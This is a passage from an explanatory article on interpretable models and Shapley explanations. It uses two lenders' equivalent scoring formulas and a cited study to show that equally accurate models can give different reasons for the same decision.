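Leblanc objects instead that an interpretable model does not guarantee the things people want it for. A lender can leave ethnicity out of a readable formula, yet postcode and income together may still reveal it. Detecting this requires statistics on the lender's decisions. Interpretable models can also be harder to train, because restricting their form can make it difficult to search for a good one. Leblanc still counts an algorithm from 1984 among the best for decision trees.

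### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find an interpretable model, but it also means that the model's reasons are not the only ones that fit the data. Suppose another lender gives points by the formula 4S + H − 3D and approves applicants with at least 2 points. It makes the same eight decisions as the first lender, and both formulas are easy to read. Yet the Shapley values for the refused applicant differ:

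| Model | Steady income | Short history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's score | +0.1875 | −0.1625 | −0.10 |
| Second lender's points | +2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The scales differ, so only the order and signs are comparable. The short history counts against the applicant more than the debt does in the first model, but less in the second.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, using 24 data sets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons. Tree-based models agreed with each other much more than with linear ones. In one example from COMPAS, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. One cause of such differences is that a linear model cannot represent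 interactions. Another may be that two models can assign the same class with very different scores, and SHAP usually explains the score.

Thackshanaramana adds that the choice of model can also change what people need to do to reverse a decision. This can happen when two models agree on the available data but differ on other possible cases. The two lenders, by contrast, agree on every possible applicant, so their counterfactuals and anchors are identical. Either lender would approve the applicant without the debt or with a long history.

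This is compatible with Rudin's argument, since an interpretable model still shows the reasons that determined the decision, but it limits what a lender can infer from them. The second lender can truthfully say that debt counted most against the applicant in its model, but not that debt predicts default better than a short history does. Thackshanaramana cites a 2023 proposal by Laberge and colleagues to report only the parts of a ranking on which the accurate models agree. For this applicant, the two lenders' models agree that income mattered most and counted in favour of the loan, and that the other two features counted against it, but not on which of those two mattered more.
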